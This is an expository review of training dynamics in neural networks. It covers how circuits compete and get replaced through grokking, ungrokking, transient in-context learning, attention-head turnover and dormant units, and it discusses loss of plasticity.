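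Similar arguments appear in work on networks that combine different kinds of input, such as text and images. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) argues that joint training amplifies a small initial imbalance between the inputs. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gradient that reaches the weaker input's part of the network. This limit is proportional to the remaining joint error, just as the gradient is in the two-path model.

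*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the idea of starvation to transformers and proposes that easily learned syntax masks the learning signal for meaning. But its derivation approximates the loss by a quadratic function, in which the gradient along each principal direction depends only on the error in that direction. In this approximation, the network would learn meaning slowly even if it had already mastered syntax, so the argument explains why the network learns the two at different speeds better than it explains competition between them.

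### Tests in language models

Hybrid language models allow a more direct test because they contain two kinds of layer that can learn the same function. Full-attention layers can look up any earlier token. Recurrent layers compress the preceding text into a fixed-size summary, which takes less computation but makes exact retrieval harder.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small hybrid models with two recurrent layers and two attention layers to copy five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. They measured a layer's contribution by replacing its output with the one it would have produced for a different digit and recording how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. In ordinary training, the recurrent layers came to dominate retrieval. When the researchers froze those layers partway through, the attention layers' contribution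 rose sharply at once, while their gradient grew gradually to about ten times that in an ordinary run. The gradual growth is compatible with a shared error, because both runs have the same error at the moment of freezing and can diverge only as training continues.

They also pretrained hybrids with 180 million to 1 billion parameters, freezing the recurrent layers for roughly the first tenth of training. At every size, these models did better on retrieval tests than models trained normally on the same amount of text. For the largest, the average score on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, rose from 32.75% to 36.04%. In a 510-million-parameter model, three attention heads were critical for retrieval after the frozen start, compared with one after normal training. Some heads that could have learned to retrieve apparently didn't do so under normal training.

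That disadvantage may be temporary. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares most of its authors with Shen and colleagues' paper, compared hybrids that combine full attention with either recurrent layers or layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. With a window of 2,048 tokens, retrieval heads in the full-attention layers formed noticeably later than with a window of 128 or 512. The larger window covers most of the useful context, so less error remains for full attention to remove. With enough training, the differences in long-text performance nearly disappeared. Qiao and colleagues trained on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, whereas Shen and colleagues used about 20, too few to show whether the gap they found would also close.

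A smaller gradient does not always mean less learning. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, followed a language model with 410 million parameters through its earliest training steps. The units most important for two related grammar tasks received 2.25 to 2.73 times as much gradient as those for a third, which the model barely learned. Yet the two groups barely differed in update size or weight size, as one would expect with a form of Adam. Li and Li do not claim that starvation caused the difference in learning. Under Adam, a component can still fail to learn a function if that function's gradient becomes small relative to noise and to the gradients for other functions.

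There is much less evidence that a shared error makes a developed component fade. The nearest case is Shen and colleagues' copying task, in which they froze the recurrent layers and later unfroze them. If the freeze had begun before about step 125, the attention layers had enough of a lead to keep improving after the unfreezing. If it had begun later, their contribution to retrieval fell again almost immediately, which is too fast for decoupled weight decay at ordinary settings. Training may have shifted the attention layers to other functions, or the model may have come to rely more on the recurrent layers while the attention weights could still retrieve. The missing error alone cannot explain the fall in either case, because it removes the pressure for a component to grow but does not reverse the changes already made to its weights. A shared error therefore mainly explains why some components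 never develop. A developed component fades only if there is also weight decay, some other limit on total strength, or updates that serve another function.

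## How a cheaper circuit replaces one that already works

In grokking, a network replaces a solution that already fits its training data with a different one. The data don't change and the training loss is already low, so the lack of remaining error that holds back slow-learning circuits cannot explain why the first solution disappears.

### Three phases of grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. They knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look back through training and separate that solution from everything else the network was doing. They tracked excluded loss and restricted loss. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing the five frequencies from the output scores, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Restricted loss is the loss after keeping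 only those frequencies.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorizes the training sums without using the five frequencies. The general circuit then grows for about 8,000 epochs with no visible effect on unseen sums, although the rising excluded loss shows that the network already uses it for the training sums. The delay probably occurs because the memorizing circuit still produces large wrong scores on unseen sums, and accuracy on them jumps only when those scores fade.

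The sum of the squared weights falls slowly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both. Decay was unusually strong in this experiment. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, a weight that gets no gradient from the loss halves about every 700 steps (each epoch was one step). Grokking took much longer with weaker decay, and it did not happen without some form of regularization (decay or another pressure towards simpler solutions).

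### Output per unit of weight

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes why weight decay removes one circuit and spares another. Even after a network gets every training example right, larger output scores still reduce the loss, because they raise the probability the network gives the right answers. Weight decay works against this by shrinking the weights, which tends to lower the scores. Together, these pressures favour efficient circuits, which produce large scores with a small weight norm.

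Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a weight norm of 10 to produce certain scores on the training examples, and a general circuit needs a norm of 6 to produce the same ones. If weight decay acts as a penalty on squared norm, the penalties are in the ratio of 100 to 36. Suppose also that each circuit multiplies two layers of weights, so its scores are proportional to its squared norm. When each circuit supplies half of the scores, the total penalty on the same scale is 50 + 18 = 68. When the general circuit supplies all of them, the total is 36. Each shift towards the general circuit lowers the penalty while the scores, and therefore the training loss, stay the same.

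The transfer can be incomplete. If scores grow in proportion to the weight norm, as they do with a single layer of weights, the combination with the smallest total weight norm takes about 26% of the scores from the memorizing circuit. Varma and colleagues proved for a simple model that training can end with either a mixture of circuits or a single one, depending on how scores grow with the weights.

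The two-path model with decay also shows why the replacement is slow. The cheaper circuit is the path with the higher gain, 100/36 or about 2.8 times as high. If the memorizing path has a gain of 1 and the general path starts so weak that the memorizing path fits the data first, the error settles at λ, the decay coefficient. The memorizing path then stops growing, but the general path still grows at the rate 2λ(2.8 − 1), or about 3.6λ. Once the general path dominates, it holds the error near λ/2.8, and the memorizing path shrinks at a rate of about 1.3λ. Both rates are proportional to λ, so with weak decay the replacement takes far longer than the original fit.

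On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested both conditions in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths were trainable. The general circuit never grew when they made it less efficient, and the network generalized without delay when they let both circuits learn equally fast.

These calculations all treat weight decay as a penalty on the loss. The transformers in these experiments were trained with AdamW, which does not apply decay that way, so the account depends on experiments that test its predictions.

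### Why memorizing costs more with more data

A general circuit already gives the right answer on a new example, so it needs no additional weight, but a memorizing circuit has to store almost every new example separately. The memorizing circuit's norm for a given score should therefore rise with the size of the training set, while the general circuit's norm stays the same. The memorizing circuit that needed a norm of 10 might need only 5 to store a much smaller set, which is less than the general circuit's 6. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

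To measure the norm each kind of circuit needs, the researchers trained networks that contained only one kind. They produced memorizing networks by training on random answers, which follow no rule. They produced general ones by training on large datasets and keeping the networks in which the circular representation of numbers accounted for more than 95% of the output scores. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the general ones. Results varied considerably between random starts, and at the extremes some memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones.

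### Ungrokking

If circuits' relative efficiency determines which one survives, reducing the training set should make a network lose a general solution it already has. Varma and colleagues predicted and then tested this effect, which they called ungrokking.

Researchers first trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums until the networks answered every one correctly. They then continued training on a small subset and tested the networks on the sums they had removed. They used seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 sums (about 3% to 12% of the total), with ten random starts for each. Accuracy on the removed sums began at 100%. With the smallest subsets it fell to nearly zero, and with about 800 to 1,000 sums some runs settled near 70%. Above a fairly sharp threshold it stayed high. Accuracy on the remaining training sums was 100% throughout.

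As the team had also predicted, final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay. Stronger decay raises the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it should speed up the change without moving the threshold. The team also found ungrokking in many of nine further tasks.

Ungrokking differs from most forgetting because the second stage of training contains no new examples. The general circuit still solves every remaining sum. The restoring gradient still keeps the network accurate on those sums, but a more efficient circuit can now provide that accuracy, even though it fails on the sums removed from training. Outer selection cannot account for the loss, because it happens within single runs and Varma and colleagues plotted all 70 of them.

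Their measurements do not show whether the general circuit was suppressed or erased. The ratio of the general circuit's score for the right answer to the memorizing circuit's score changed by a factor of about a million across the dataset sizes. But this ratio comes from the outputs, so it reveals little about what the internal activations still encode.

The threshold also depends on a network's history. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starts on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six ended with middling accuracy. One reached about 70% with roughly 2,000 sums, more than twice as many as the ungrokking runs needed for the same accuracy. An established general circuit can therefore survive on much less data than a new one needs to form. If the threshold depended only on the circuits' relative efficiency, it would be the same in both cases, so Varma and colleagues conclude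 that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

### A few units take over from many

In modular addition, the two solutions share most of the network. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied a task where the solutions use different units. The input is a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network is not told which three. It had 1,000 hidden units and was trained on 1,000 examples using SGD and weight decay.

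Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest group of units that still reproduced every prediction by deleting those with the smallest incoming weights. This group was large before the network generalized. Afterwards it contained six units in three runs and eight in the other two. These sizes match two explicit constructions for computing the product of three values. A four-unit solution also exists, but training did not produce it.

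The average weight norm of the winning units was similar to that of the other units until shortly before the transition, when it rose rapidly. Units that had been active during memorization grew slightly at first and then shrank to almost nothing, and the losing group's predictions became less accurate. This fits the late loss of units that Sager and colleagues saw in their addition networks. But Merrill and colleagues identified the winning group at the end of training and traced it backwards, without testing the effect of changing its size. The same weight decay and shrinking error could have caused both the winning units' growth and the other units' decline, without either change causing the other.

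The early solution can involve more than memorization. In a transformer trained on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that accuracy before grokking matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training set in reverse order. The network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a before it learned to add. Sometimes a general solution also forms without having to displace another. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), which supports the norm-based account, reports that networks trained on this product task with abundant data learn the rule directly, without a delay.

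### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, so efficiency under decay cannot be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their account. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour the general circuit, with decay adding to the effect.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes the apparent need for weight decay largely to rounding errors. A network turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Once all its training answers are right, it can reduce the loss just by scaling up every score. Eventually the wrong answers' exponentials become so small relative to the right answer's that 32-bit arithmetic drops them from the total. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the right answer's score gets no gradient,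 and learning stops before the network generalizes.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without regularization on modular addition, a product task like Merrill and colleagues' and a small set of handwritten digits, while their weight norms rose substantially. Removing the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores made the networks generalize without the usual delay. The fact that Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay is therefore weak evidence that a falling norm causes generalization. Rounding errors do not explain ungrokking, though, in which a network loses a general solution it has already reached.

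A broader version of the efficiency account replaces weight norm with whatever quantity training penalizes. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) induced grokking with penalties that favour zero weights or low-rank matrices. The weight norm often grew while these networks generalized. Notsawo et al. also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the penalty strength, as in the two-path model. In the mathematical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), delayed generalization persists without weight decay, and regularization determines whether the network can reach a given test accuracy.

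The critical dataset size also depends on what the training examples contain. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a teacher network on sums modulo 113, then trained a student on sums modulo 107 with the teacher's output probabilities as an additional signal. The student generalized from 20% of the sums, with or without weight decay, while networks without a teacher failed at that size even after 30,000 iterations. Singh and colleagues argue that this refutes accounts based on weight decay, but the teacher supplied information that ordinary answers lack, which could change how quickly and efficiently the student learns either circuit. They also put the critical size at about 25% of all sums, but one of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized from 12% after some 18 million epochs, so short runs can't show whether replacement is impossible or only slow.

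Generalization can also disappear without weight decay or any change in the data. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network on handwritten digits for about ten million steps. Test accuracy rose late, peaked at around one million steps and then collapsed, while training accuracy remained perfect. With decay, the drop was smaller. They describe the collapse as a return to chance, but their plot for the digits shows accuracy of about 50%, and guessing among ten digits would give 10%. They propose that a pattern of abnormally large weights caused the collapse. They identified this pattern with a diagnostic tool that Martin developed, so independent confirmation would be valuable. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports a qualitatively similar late collapse that depends on the strength of decay, but the weight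 patterns appeared at a different time. The efficiency account predicts neither collapse, because the dataset never shrank.

### Other tasks and larger models

A network can reach the general solution without first building a memorizing one. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) kept the data, architecture and regularization fixed and changed only the scale of the starting weights. Large starting weights produced grokking, while small ones produced steady learning, in which training and test accuracy rise together. On modular addition, both kinds of network learned the same circular representation.

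The steadily trained networks could nevertheless be more compact. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer and recorded how accuracy fell. In one range of settings, steadily trained addition networks tolerated much more deletion than grokked ones. In one setting with ten times the usual decay, deleting 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5%. This advantage disappeared with larger minibatches, and a network that tolerates deletion does not necessarily have a low weight norm. Still, the result is no evidence that replacing a memorizing circuit produces an especially efficient network.

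The second task was to recognize whether a grid of simulated magnetic spins was ordered or disordered. Grokked and steadily trained networks again learned the same feature, the energy of the grid. But while test accuracy was low, the grokking networks did not get better at representing the energy, and their weights moved almost straight towards zero. Grokking therefore does not always involve the long circuit-formation phase seen in modular addition, even when weight decay plays a large part.

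Large language models fit the theory's conditions less closely. Varma and colleagues expect them to contain many families of circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, each contributing something different, whereas modular addition has two clearly separated families that do the same job. They point to a possible parallel in concurrent work on induction heads. A transformer trained without weight decay learned to pick up patterns from its input text but later relied on answers stored in its weights instead, while weight decay kept the earlier ability strong. They hypothesise that efficiency explains the difference.

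A late rise in test accuracy does not by itself prove that one circuit has replaced another. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found transformers that showed grokking in their behaviour without forming the expected general circuit. Even when networks had the circuit, they transferred poorly to new facts. The study covers only transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers.

Weight decay would also replace a circuit much more slowly at ordinary settings. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, decay is 100 times slower than in the experiments on modular addition. If replacement slowed in proportion, a change that took 10,000 steps in those experiments would take about a million. That is possible in a long pretraining run but is far more than most fine-tuning runs use.

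## Parts that are reused for a different function

A circuit can also stop working without its weights shrinking. If it has two stages and training changes only the first, the behaviour disappears even though the second stage is intact. The best-documented case is a small transformer that learns to take answers from its input, loses this ability later in training, and keeps using half of the circuit for a different function.

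### Learning from the input

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task or pattern from examples in the input, without any change to the weights. If a text mentions an invented person called Orla Venn, for instance, a language model can complete the next "Orla" with "Venn", although the name never occurred in its training data. An induction circuit does this with attention heads in two successive layers:

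1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Venn" then also carries the information that "Orla" came before.
2. When "Orla" appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position that carries this information and raises the score of the token there, which is "Venn".

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied such a circuit in a transformer made up of only two attention layers, with eight heads each. The training data were images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, with 20 images per class. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by its label, and then a third image whose label the network had to predict. One of the first two images always came from the same class as the third,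 so the network could find the matching image and copy its label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store each class's label in its weights.

The strategy that eventually won uses both the context and the weights. The network takes the two labels in the context as candidates and picks the one that its weights associate with the third image, ignoring which image each label is next to. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the right label was missing from the context, the network was correct only 0.08% of the time, even after much longer training, so it had learned almost no ability to label images from the weights alone.

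Both strategies give the right answer on the training data, so ordinary accuracy does not show which one the network uses. The researchers therefore used a flip test, which swaps the two labels in the context. Suppose one character had label 24 throughout training and another had label 25. In the test, the first appears with 25 and the second with 24, and the network has to label a new image of the first. In-context learning gives 25, and the rival strategy gives 24. A score of 1 means the network always follows the context, and 0 means it always follows the stored association.

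In-context learning appeared early and dominated at first. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences (roughly 94,000 to 625,000 steps), while the flip score fell. By the end, the flip score was 0.

### A new first layer for the same second layer

The second-layer heads do almost the same thing under both strategies. They attend to one of the two labels and copy it to the output. Singh and colleagues confirmed the copying by forcing each head's attention towards one label or the other and finding that the network's answer matched that label.

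The change happened in the first layer. During in-context learning, some of its heads attended from each label to the image before it, so the label's position carried information about that image and the second layer could compare it with the new one. Later, the first-layer heads attended from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues think these heads learned to turn a label into a typical image of its class, which the second layer could still compare with the new image, but they could not verify this directly.

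They tested each layer's role by combining layers from different points in the same training run. First they replaced the second layer of every saved checkpoint with the one from the end of training. Except in the earliest phase, these hybrids behaved like the original checkpoints, and in-context learning rose and fell at the usual times. The final second layer could therefore still support in-context learning when combined with a first layer from earlier in training, even though the final network no longer learned in context. When they instead kept the first layer from one checkpoint and varied the second, behaviour stayed as it was at that checkpoint.

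Singh and colleagues list no weight decay among their training settings, so the change most likely happened because updates that improved the rival strategy altered the first-layer heads. Measuring the weight norm in the second layer would not have revealed the loss of the trained behaviour.

The stored associations also show why it can be hard to tell which component does what. The second layer has eight heads with eight dimensions each, far too few to give each of the 12,800 classes its own direction. Networks can get around such limits through superposition, representing many features along overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. The evidence for superposition here is preliminary. On average the eight heads looked alike, but on single sequences their attention often differed. Sharpening one head's attention improved accuracy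 when it was the only active head in its layer, but often reduced accuracy when the others were active too. If features overlap, a component can lose one of its functions while its other functions keep its weights large.

### Why the losing strategy appears at all

An induction circuit is hard to learn because neither of its stages is much use without the other. Singh and colleagues found that the rival strategy helps by training the second stage. When they trained a new network on data with random labels in each sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, it made little progress for a long time. Another network, which started with the frozen second layer from the end of the standard run, learned quickly. This is also a relearning test with an untrained baseline, and it shows that much of the old circuit was still usable after the behaviour had disappeared.

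That second layer came from a network that had once learned in context, which might explain why it helped, so the researchers repeated the experiment with second layers from a run in which only the rival strategy could work. These also helped, but only if taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run. Earlier layers had not learned enough, and later ones were probably too specialized. A reused part can therefore lose its original function if training for the new one continues to reshape it.

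In-context learning also has to develop before the network fully learns the rival strategy. A network that had fully learned the rival did not develop in-context learning when it was switched to the standard data, which is consistent with the rival having already removed most of the shared error. But the rival did not depend on in-context learning, since it developed at nearly the normal speed in a network whose first-layer heads could not attend to the previous token.

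### A model with two shared parts

Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with gradient descent on four vectors. Apart from scaling factors, the loss is

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are the correct values. The symbol ⊗ means taking every product of one entry from each vector, so a strategy works only when all three of its vectors are right. The first factor is the error of in-context learning, and the second is the error of the rival. Both strategies use b and c, which represent the second layer, while a and d are the two competing versions of the first layer. In the simulations, d had 160 entries and the others had 20, which made the rival slower to learn.

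The network learns a first, but with μ = 0.1 the first factor never reaches zero, so the loss can still fall as its rival, d, improves. Once d's error reaches zero, the whole product is zero whatever the value of a, so the data provide no gradient to restore a. The last term equals α‖a‖²‖d‖², and its gradient with respect to a is 2α‖d‖²a. This has the same form as weight decay, with a strength that grows with the size of d, and it pulls a back to zero.

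Singh and colleagues assumed this last term rather than deriving it from the transformer. It represents the fact that attention to one position leaves less for another, since a head's attention weights add up to one. In the model, the second strategy briefly got worse as the first neared completion. The transformer's loss curves contained the same small reversal, which they had not noticed before.

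If μ is zero, both strategies can remove the whole loss, and the faster one wins permanently. The researchers looked for a change in the data that would have the same effect. In-context learning normally has to match two different images of the same character, while the rival strategy matches an image to a label that never changes. When they made the matching image in the context identical to the one the network had to label, in-context learning persisted.

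The change also helped in 12-layer transformers that included the usual non-attention layers. In-context learning faded only partly in these models without the change, and showed no sign of fading with it. Fading is not always permanent, since in-context learning disappeared and later came back in a two-layer network with non-attention layers and only five images per class.

### A tendency that later heads counteract

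A behaviour can also disappear because another component develops and counteracts it. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines this possibility in Pythia, a family of open language models, each with 154 public checkpoints. The test sentences mention one name once and another twice. For example, "When Anna and Paul reached the station, Paul handed the ticket to" should be continued with "Anna".

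Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. Their accuracy at choosing between the two names fell well below 50% after 1,000 to 2,000 of 143,000 steps and later rose almost to 100%. Over the same period, the 160-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily. When this model's accuracy was lowest, its most likely next word was neither name on almost 99% of the prompts, so the reversal concerns only the relative scores of the two names.

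Dahiya and Blondin looked for attention heads that favoured the repeated name. They selected the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. This improved the score of the right name relative to the repeated one at every model size. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' effect moved to the new name, which shows that the heads were copying.

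The single head that contributed most to the right answer at the end of training lowers the score of the repeated name. In the smallest of the three models, this head gave the name's second mention under 1% of its attention at the low point and 85% a thousand steps later. Transplanting this head's final weights into the early model was enough to reverse the wrong preference on average.

| Measurement | 160M parameters | 410M | 1B |
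|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Score difference at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Change when the copying heads are replaced there | +0.804 | +0.285 | +0.381 |
| Score difference there after the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Share of the gap to the final model closed by the transplant | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Score difference at the end of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
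| The same after replacing the suppressing head | +1.131 | +1.337 | +1.634 |

A positive score difference favours the right name. The copying heads were tested on separate prompts, so their effect cannot be added directly to the other scores.

The suppressing head does not fully account for the recovery. When the head was removed at the end of training, the models still chose the right name in 78%, 90% and 99% of cases. If the copying tendency had survived unchanged and only this head had outweighed it, removing the head should have brought the wrong preference back. Other suppressing heads may have compensated, since a separate search found 14 in the 160-million-parameter model.

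The copying heads themselves also became less harmful. Replacing them helped much less at later checkpoints, and in the 160-million-parameter model these heads, which had earlier contributed to the wrong answer, eventually supported the right one. Their own weights may have changed, or later components may have started using the same output differently. In either case, the early tendency was not simply erased or suppressed.

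### Turnover during pretraining

Common abilities are needed throughout pretraining, so the gradient restores them if they weaken. But the gradient maintains the output, regardless of which component produces it. An attention head can therefore lose its function without any loss of performance if another head takes over at the same time.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, reported several cases in which one attention head lost a function and another took it over, in Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head raised the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function near the end of training, just as a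 head in a later layer became better at it. These changes hardly affected performance on the tasks.

The overall method was more stable than the individual heads. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the name task depended on the expected types of head, and found no dramatic shifts once the circuit had formed. Circuit membership was also steadier in larger models. Some of the turnover they measured may be superficial. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections that recovered 80% of the model's performance, so a head of marginal importance can drop out without having changed much.

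An attention head sometimes switches to a related function during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tracked heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 steps. Function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task demonstrated by the examples in the prompt, developed from about step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had earlier been induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the strongest induction heads at the end of training had earlier been function-vector heads.

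Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the fall in a head's induction score. Induction may help the head learn its later function and then disappear, or the head may perform both functions, which makes its attention more varied and lowers the score. They favour the first explanation, partly because removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced accuracy on these tasks about as little as removing random heads. This result is consistent with induction having become less important, but it cannot show what an individual head stopped doing.

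Smaller features change too. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. It used crosscoders, which learn a common list of features from the activations of several checkpoints, and estimated how much each feature contributed to subject-verb agreement. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

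In Pythia, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" mattered most after 1 billion tokens of training, while one for prepositions mattered almost only at the end. A feature for "man" had 52% of its total measured effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion, so a feature that seems to have disappeared can become important again. Each percentage is relative to the same feature's effect at other checkpoints and doesn't measure how much the model relied on that feature.

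How often components change function remains unclear. Yin and Steinhardt report "many" heads without giving a share, and Tigges and colleagues illustrate the handovers with individual heads from one of their smaller models. Any count would also depend on the threshold for deciding that a head performs a function and on how far apart the checkpoints are, since a head that loses a function and regains it before the next checkpoint appears not to have changed.

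## Units that fall silent during long or changing training

An attention head that loses one function usually still performs another. A unit can also stop responding altogether, and further training may be unable to revive it. This happens most during long training on changing tasks, where networks also tend to get worse at learning anything new.

### Dead, dormant and always-on units

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes z = w·x + b, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a trainable constant b, and outputs h = max(0, z). When z is negative, a small change in w or b leaves the output at zero, so the gradient on both is zero. The gradient on each outgoing weight is proportional to h, so it is also zero. If z is negative on every training example, the unit is dead, and the data no longer update any of its weights.

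A single large update can silence a unit. Suppose z lies between 0.1 and 0.5 on all examples, and an update after a change of task lowers b by 0.6, making z negative on all of them. Weight decay cannot undo this, because shrinking w and b by the same fraction leaves the sign of z unchanged. The unit can still recover if its inputs change, either because new data arrive or because training alters the earlier layers.

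Dormant units include dead units and units that still respond weakly. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) scores each unit by dividing its mean absolute activation by the average for its layer, so a dead unit scores 0. If four units have mean activations of 3.0, 2.0, 0.97 and 0.03, the layer average is 1.5 and the scores are 2.0, 1.33, 0.65 and 0.02. The last unit is dormant if the threshold is 0.1, because its score is below that, but not if the threshold is 0.01. Researchers have used both thresholds.

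A ReLU unit can also fail in the opposite way, by being active on almost every input. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) measures a unit's firing rate, the fraction of inputs on which z is positive. When the rate is near 100%, the unit just passes on a weighted sum. It still receives gradient, but it does nothing a linear function could not do, and the dormancy score does not detect this.

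### Moving targets in reinforcement learning

Sokar and colleagues studied networks that learn to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Their main network, DQN, estimates the future reward of each possible action. It computes its training targets partly from its own earlier estimates, so the targets keep changing. The share of dead units rose steadily during training.

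To find the cause, the team trained one image classifier with fixed labels and another with labels they reshuffled periodically. Dormant units became rarer with fixed labels but more common with reshuffled ones, and their number jumped at each reshuffle. In reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded games, dormancy still increased, but it decreased when the researchers also fixed the targets. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

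Units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant. Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, periodically gives these units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. This hardly changes the network's output at first, so the benefit must come from later learning. Across 17 games, ReDo did better than weight decay or periodically resetting a whole layer. When the researchers reset random units or the most active ones instead, performance collapsed.

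### Thousands of tasks in a row

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks, whereas forgetting is a decline in its performance on old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated loss of plasticity on long sequences of tasks, including one built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each ImageNet task was to tell two kinds of object apart, with 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The researchers reset the output layer between tasks and kept the network's other weights.

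On early tasks, the network got up to 88% of test images right. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network or worse, depending on the learning rate. The tasks had not become harder, so the network had become worse at learning. When Robine and colleagues repeated the benchmark, most units' firing rates fell towards zero, mainly in the later layers.

A second experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, and added five classes at a time while keeping the earlier ones in the training data. Once all 100 classes had been added, the network's accuracy was 5% below that of a network retrained from scratch. In Robine and colleagues' version, 50.0% of the units were dormant by the end.

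The third used 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels in a different scrambled order. Up to 25% of the units had died by the end at one learning rate. The average weight also grew, and the effective rank fell. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's outputs use, so it is low when many units carry nearly the same information. Dohare and colleagues then compared several common methods on this task:

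| Change to plain training | Dead units | Average weight size | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights | Keep increasing | Stops growing | Keeps falling | Reduced |
| The same penalty plus small random changes to the weights | Fewer | Stops growing | Lower | Almost none |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | Similar | Similar | Similar | Worse |
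| Adam instead of SGD | Rise early to about 60% | Similar | Falls sharply early on | Severe |

The weight penalty improved learning even though dead units kept accumulating, and dropout made learning worse without increasing the number of dead units. So the number of dead units alone does not determine plasticity.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units throughout training. After each ordinary gradient step, it does the following in every hidden layer:

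1. It updates each unit's utility, a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the summed sizes of its outgoing weights. Each update keeps 99% of the old value and adds 1% of the new one.
2. It sets aside units that are too young to replace. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a unit was protected for its first 1,000 updates.
3. It adds a small fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. When the counter passes 1, the unit with the lowest utility is due for replacement and the counter drops by 1.
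4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its utility and age.

With a fraction of 0.00001 and a layer of 512 units, this replaces about one unit every 200 steps. The zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from disturbing the network's output, but they also give it a utility of zero. Without the protected period, it would soon be replaced again.

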